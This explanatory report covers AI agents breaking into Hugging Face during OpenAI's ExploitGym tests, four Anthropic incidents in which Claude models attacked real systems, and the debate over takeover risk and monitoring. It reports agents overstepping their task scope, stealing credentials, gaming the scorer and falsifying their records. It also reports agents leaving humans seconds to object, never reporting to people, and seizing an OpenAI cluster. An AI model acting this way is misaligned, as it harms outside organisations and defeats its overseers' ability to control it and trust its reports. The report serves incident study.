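The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program and a description of one weakness in it, and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

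OpenAI wanted to know the models' full abilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

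| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the board began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board | 0 |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins | 35 |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent finds a way to read private data on a Hugging Face server | 54 |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 65 |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's coordinators | 75 |
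| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face records the last action | 111 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | about 250 |

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. It closed the security holes, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But some GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recovering data once it has been public.

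### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their tasks were scored. They had little need to steal the answers, because within four hours they had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Some had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

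Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An AI analysis of their motives found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought broader access or credentials. An agent could have several motives, but the scorer was the main one for about 60 of them.

The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have had a perfect score on the first night by submitting the flags they had worked out, and they had nothing to gain from the break-in.

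OpenAI's goal for the agents was to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score by any means. The company found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents' goal falls somewhere between a misspecified objective and an independent goal, because OpenAI's rewards encouraged it even though nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

Several subgoals followed from this goal, including access to other systems, information, credentials and cooperation. None of these were in the agents' instructions. There is good evidence that the agents pursued them as means to an end. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up only 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. As in the laboratory tests with a blocked route, part of the pattern may arise because stuck agents work for longer and so have more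 time to come across a message board.

The agents were also persistent as a group. An earlier set had built a message board during training, which OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased in early July while repairing the system it ran on. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had built two more boards. The agent that started the main one had no information about any earlier board. Separate agents had independently found the same method, but most were copies of one model with similar tasks, so this is weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

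Self-preservation, the first subgoal on Bostrom's list, was often missing. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something useful to the others. One agent that still had a large budget decided that its own run was already worth almost nothing and that sacrificing it was rational.

But helping other agents with their tasks didn't raise an agent's own score. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of its earlier training of models to work in teams. It also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. This had begun as a means, but for those agents it had started to work like a goal in itself.

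The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer and very rarely about fooling people. This is only partly reassuring, because incident investigators rely on the same records.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, which weakens these findings about motive.

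### The agents that declined

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Many acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One gave these reasons for going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused some actions, but scruples seldom changed what the agents did. One judged that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed away from it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first obeyed.

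None of the agents told a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had no way to report, though they had not looked for one.

The agents sometimes asked one another for permission, but they left little time for an answer. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Another announced a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. A person could have intervened only by reading the board at that moment.

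### Too slow, or not watching?

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The count includes preparations made before the break-in. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. On 11 July, the busiest day, there were 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

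The agents' decisions came far more slowly than the trades of Knight Capital's faulty software, though Hugging Face described the decisions as coming "at machine speed", in a passage skybrian reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Ten people who each took one action a minute for eight hours a day would have reached 17,600 actions in under four days. The work would have exhausted them, and they could not also have read tens of thousands of messages.

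The agents' advantage came more from their numbers and persistence than from their speed. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The attack advanced because the agents could keep replacing failed attempts with new ones. Hugging Face added that agents like these produce much more evidence for defenders to interpret. People therefore need longer to notice and understand an attack, even if no single action is especially fast.

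Hugging Face had little time to respond. The agents first read its private data early on a Saturday morning, ran their own commands on its servers about 11 hours later, and had spread much further by early Sunday. The company had no warning from OpenAI. Its own AI system, which searches security data for suspicious patterns, detected the attack, and AI agents then analysed the intruders' actions in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

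The defenders' speed therefore helped, but it did not keep the agents out. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had much more time, but it was not using its existing monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI says that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A day's warning would have given them 48 times as long to act before the break-in.

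That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI knew by August what such an attack looks like. An alert is also useless if nobody understands it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July security problem did not know about the board or its significance. They treated the problem as a software fault and restarted the tests.

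OpenAI was slow to recognise the attack even after it was over. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was affected. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they were already cancelled, and realised that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Slowing the agents down would not have solved this problem. At a fifth of the speed, they would have taken 11 days instead of 54 hours to get from the first message to Hugging Face's private data. But the agents' own actions triggered the alert of 19 July, so it would have come later too. The extra days would have helped only if somebody had used them to look for an intrusion.

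Luck also played a part. Many of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, so OpenAI cannot have been responding to it. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut the agents down.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, seven months after it had happened. Speed can't explain a delay that long, so here too the problem was that nobody had looked.

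All four began with hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and each involved a single copy of a model that had no contact with other agents. (A separate case, which AISI reported, involved a model that testers had deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).)

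Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. Its task was to break into a fictional company, and it decided to do so by publishing malicious software in a public software library that programmers use. It needed an account to publish there, an email address to open the account, and, it thought, a phone number to get the email address. It therefore looked for money to buy a phone number, which made money an instrumental subgoal, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot.

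The search for money failed, but Claude found another way to get an account. The library removed Claude's software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Claude used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

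Mythos 5 judged the same information differently in another setting, which is evidence of bias. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the incident separately, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

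A reminder to stay within the task worked well at first but soon lost much of its effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it had taken three steps since the reminder. It took about 1,900 actions in its whole run, so three steps would last roughly one to three minutes. A supervisor who corrected the model and left for a few minutes might return to find that it had resumed the attack.

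The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company's name was similar to the fictional one's. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

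After its assigned target shut down automatically, an unreleased research model moved on to neighbouring machines, which it took for part of the exercise. It ended the attack by itself when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope. When Anthropic replayed the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, but it might never stop if its decisions tended to repeat.

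Instructions that allowed the same model to give up a broken task without penalty were far more effective. With them, it gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. OpenAI likewise blames much of what its agents did on the lack of a safe way to stop, and is now training models to report impossible tasks instead of persisting with them.

The two companies' cases differ in how easily a monitor could detect the behaviour. OpenAI's agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which a monitor can pick up. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote that no real system was involved, and one of Anthropic's new monitors treated this as true and would have missed the incident. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. This is the company's assessment of its own models, though it has agreed to let METR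 investigate.

### A step towards takeover or a failure of containment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and stolen some answers. She was alarmed by what she found, and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

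In Cotra's scenario, a takeover begins inside an AI company. Agents would keep copies of themselves running there without permission, weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of its research, and later of the governments and armies that had come to depend on its models. Cotra thinks the leading models will probably be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

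The 50% figure is an impression, and there is no scale for measuring it. Cotra also accepts that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. One of her readers wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since a system trying very hard to complete a task may find communication and concealment useful. On that view, the danger should end once the task is complete.

But the agents' projects already outlasted individual agents. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed the work of hundreds of others. Between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face locked them out, agents also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This is closer to the first step on Cotra's route than anything they did at Hugging Face, though there is no evidence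 that they meant to stay in the cluster.

Several security specialists saw a more familiar kind of failure. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, applied the same lesson to Anthropic. Andrew Chipman of ProCircular, quoted in Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, said that OpenAI should have physically separated its test environment from the public internet. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged people in cybersecurity to put the event in perspective.

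They are right that isolation would have prevented the intrusion, and Anthropic says the same of its own incidents. But OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got through them by combining previously unknown flaws. Isolation also helps little once a company deploys agents, because an agent that books hotels or repairs software has to reach other systems.

The models had been instructed to hack something, which may have made them more likely to hack something else. OpenAI later tested this in a simulation and found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is the best evidence that the danger was specific to the test conditions, although OpenAI designed the simulation after the intrusion.

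OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that models first built a message board in training, not during a cybersecurity test. The hacking exercise therefore does not explain how the behaviour began. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file.

For most of that earlier history, the public has only OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the outside investigators to look at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But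 they could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and that evidence would best show whether it will return.

Later disclosures suggest that AI models also take unwanted actions other than hacking. In October Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a police force a false tip about a murder, and that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the four break-ins and said they had done minimal harm.
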